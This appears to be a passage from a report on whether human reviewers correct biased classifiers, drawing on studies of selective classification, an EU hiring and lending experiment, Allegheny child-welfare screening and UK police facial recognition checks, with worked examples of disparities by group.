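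- **Checking every flag.** A person confirms or cancels each positive decision the model makes. DWP and British police both work this way.

People who review doubtful cases can correct both misses and wrongful flags, but they never see the model's high-confidence errors. If they review flagged cases instead, they see high-confidence wrongful flags but no misses.

### When the model is confidently wrong

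A classifier's score usually doubles as its measure of confidence. A score near 0 or 1 counts as confident, and one near the threshold as doubtful. Suppose a hospital's classifier looks for a lung disease and learned mostly from men's scans. In women the disease looks different, and the model confidently classes many sick women as healthy. The hospital has the model pass doubtful scans to a radiologist. (The figures are invented.)

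| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on all 1,000 scans | 100 | 150 |
| Accuracy on all scans | 90% | 85% |
| Doubtful scans passed to the radiologist | 200 | 100 |
| Model errors among the doubtful scans | 80 | 30 |
| Errors on the scans the model keeps | 20 | 120 |
| Accuracy on the scans the model keeps | 97.5% | 86.7% |

The model's overall accuracy rises from 87.5% to 91.8%, but the gap between men and women grows from 5 points to about 11. The gap would grow even if the radiologist read every doubtful scan correctly, because 120 errors would remain for women and 20 for men. Women would then have six times as many errors as men, compared with 1.5 times before. Women still fare slightly better than before, so a hospital that looks only at totals would probably be pleased with the result.

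Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found this pattern in real data. They trained ordinary models on five datasets of photos, X-rays and text, each containing a misleading clue. In the chest X-rays, for example, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then misses the fluid in patients without a tube, who may not have been diagnosed yet.

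The researchers divided each dataset by the correct answer and the clue, then made the models abstain more and more often. Average accuracy rose on all five datasets. In the group where each model did worst, the results were much less encouraging:

- On celebrity photos, where the model had to identify hair colour and gender was the misleading clue, accuracy in the worst group fell as the model abstained more.
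- On bird photos, chest X-rays and online comments, it sometimes rose a little and sometimes fell.
- On pairs of sentences, it rose from 65% to 75% when the model abstained on half of all cases. In the second-worst group, it rose from 77% to 95%.

Jones and colleagues also explain why accuracy can fall. They give each prediction a margin, which is the model's confidence, counted as positive if the prediction is right and negative if it is wrong. If the model abstains whenever its confidence is below a limit *t*, its accuracy on the remaining cases is

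share of margins above *t* / (share above *t* + share below −*t*).

Suppose the margins in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the model abstains when its confidence is below 1.

| Average margin in the group | Accuracy on all cases | Accuracy after abstention |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 96% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 68% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 32% |

In the last group, most of the confident predictions are wrong, so dropping the doubtful ones lowers accuracy on the rest. Jones and colleagues proved that, for a broad family of symmetric curves, abstention raises a group's accuracy if the model was already right at least half the time on that group, and lowers it otherwise. A group can also gain from abstention and still fall further behind, as the middle row shows.

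Abstention worked much better on models trained to do well in their worst group. These models started with similar accuracy across groups, and the worst group's accuracy rose steadily as they abstained more, although small gaps remained for the birds and X-rays. Only the training required group labels. This is good evidence that abstention works best after developers have repaired the base model. The study measured only the cases that the models decided themselves, so it does not show how well people would have handled the rest.

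An organisation that can't retrain its model can still change which cases it sends to human reviewers. The hospital could send the radiologist a random sample of scans that the model confidently classed as healthy. That would reveal the missed disease in women, and the hospital could then have a radiologist read more women's scans.

### Do reviewers correct a biased model?

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this in an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). The participants made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some received recommendations from a system programmed to be fair, and others from one that discriminated. Gaudeul and colleagues followed the experiment with interviews and workshops.

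Participants were just as likely to follow the discriminatory system's advice as the fair system's, according to a summary by the EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission team behind the study. If human review corrected bias, they should have rejected the discriminatory system's advice more often. The fair system reduced gender bias in the final decisions but did not eliminate it. Changing the model therefore improved fairness more than professional oversight did.

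An earlier account by the EU Policy Lab (2024) instead emphasises that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". The two descriptions are compatible. A reviewer who rejects seven in ten recommendations from either system is independent, but rejects good advice as readily as bad and relies on personal judgement instead. That judgement may also be biased, as it was among Amsterdam's caseworkers. The participants worked through scenarios, so people responsible for real applicants might take more care, or have less time to do so.

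Ben Green reached a similarly pessimistic view after surveying 41 policies that call for human oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect, and that the policies do harm by making faulty algorithms seem acceptable and letting agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility. Green would instead require an agency to justify its use of an algorithm, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and get public approval before adopting it.

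Some evidence, however, suggests that human reviewers can reduce disparities. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners use a risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, examined four years of these decisions. If the county had followed the algorithm alone, the gap between Black and white children in the rate of investigation would have been 20%. The screeners' decisions reduced it to 9%. In interviews, the screeners said they assessed the family's whole situation and allowed for the algorithm's limitations. A smaller gap in investigations doesn't prove that errors became more equal, and the effect on accuracy was less clear.

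HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, also concludes from a case study of credit lending that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases. This supports using people for cases that a model cannot resolve, but it doesn't show that reviewers notice when a confident model is biased.

The Allegheny result suggests that reviewers can narrow a disparity when they have information the model lacks. The Commission's experiment suggests that professional experience alone is not enough. Both conclusions seem right but remain tentative, because neither study compared the same reviewers with and without extra information.

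### The visual checks on police face searches

British police put two human checks between a facial recognition search and an arrest. According to POST, Parliament's science and technology office, an operator verifies the matches and passes them to an investigating officer, who should then look for other evidence before acting.

The Home Office relied on these checks when the National Physical Laboratory found bias in the algorithm. In its summary of the test, *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*, the Home Office says that police reissued training and guidance on their "long-standing manual safeguards" and that it is confident existing practices protect the public from the bias. But the laboratory tested the algorithm without the operators, so its results do not show how the visual checks affect the disparity.

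If operators caught the same share of false matches in every group, they would protect many innocent people but leave the ratio of false matches between groups unchanged, as would any filter that is equally accurate for every group. Operators may also make unequal errors. People tend to be worse at telling apart faces from ethnic groups other than their own, and the algorithm shows them the strangers who look most alike.

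The government asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to look at whether the bias had affected people, as the minister, Jones, told Parliament. The inspectorate published its report on searches of recorded images on 11 November 2026. Bot Mutiny relays these findings from the Guardian's coverage:

- Some investigators did not know that a match is intelligence, which needs further enquiries, and not evidence.
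- Some did not always make enough of those enquiries before acting on a possible match.
- In a small number of cases, officers relied on a match too heavily and took inappropriate action as a result.

CaraComp notes that forces also failed to record some searches, so a person could become a suspect with no record of why. These gaps make it hard to count the people the bias has affected. Neither account of the inspection gives the number affected or the operators' error rates by ethnic group.

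These findings undermine the Home Office's confidence that established practice is enough, because the second check depends on investigators who understand what a match means. They don't show that the visual checks usually fail. The data regulator, the ICO, had already found both good practice and room for improvement in its audits of Essex and Leicestershire police (*Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use*, ICO, 2026). In August it was still pressing forces to follow its recommendations (*ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll*, Muncaster, 2026).

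### What reviewers need

Reviewers need information that the model lacks. A caseworker who sees only the monthly payslips that led the benefits model to err will probably misjudge the same irregular earners. One who can telephone the applicant or ask for a year of bank statements has a chance of finding the error. In a police search, the operator compares the same two photos that the algorithm compared, while the investigator can find out where the suspect was at the time. The investigator's check therefore adds the most new information, but inspectors found that some officers neglected it.

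Reviewers also need time. Green says in an interview quoted by Hindi (2025), in *Green*, that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. Based on the inspectorate's figures, about 216,000 police searches returned at least one possible match in the year to March 2026, or roughly 590 a day. If an operator spent ten minutes on each, the visual checks alone would occupy about 22 people full time. The enquiries that follow can take far longer. An organisation that adopts a classifier to save staff time will be tempted to cut back on this work.

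Reviewers also need authority to overrule the model, but this does little for fairness if they have reason not to use it. If an agency reprimands caseworkers who clear fraudulent claims but never notices those who uphold wrongful flags, caseworkers will learn to uphold flags. In the Commission's interviews, participants put their company's interests before fairness, and the study identified a need for guidance on when to override a recommendation. The EU's AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can disregard or reverse the output. *Better together*, an article on the Act, identifies correcting bias as one way human oversight is meant to serve fairness.

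Finally, the organisation needs records of overrulings by group. The benefits model from the first section flags 200 people in group A, 80 of them wrongly, and 280 in group B, 120 of them wrongly. Suppose reviewers cancel 60 wrongful flags in each group and no correct ones:

| | Group A | Group B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags cancelled | 60 of 200 (30%) | 60 of 280 (21%) | 120 of 480 (25%) |
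| Wrongful flags left | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| False positive rate after review | 2.5% | 7.5% | 5% |

After review, an honest applicant from group B is three times as likely as one from group A to remain flagged, up from 1.5 times before. The agency could miss this if it looked only at the combined figure, which shows that reviewers overrule a quarter of all flags and are right every time. With separate figures for each group, it would ask why reviewers cancel fewer flags in group B, even though a slightly larger share of that group's flags are wrong.

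Overruling rates do not show whether the reviewers were right, so the agency should also have a second team re-examine a random sample of upheld and cancelled flags without knowing the first decision. Police could test their operators more directly by adding known false matches to the ordinary workload and comparing how often operators accept them for each ethnic group. This would require safeguards to stop any of the false matches from reaching an investigator.
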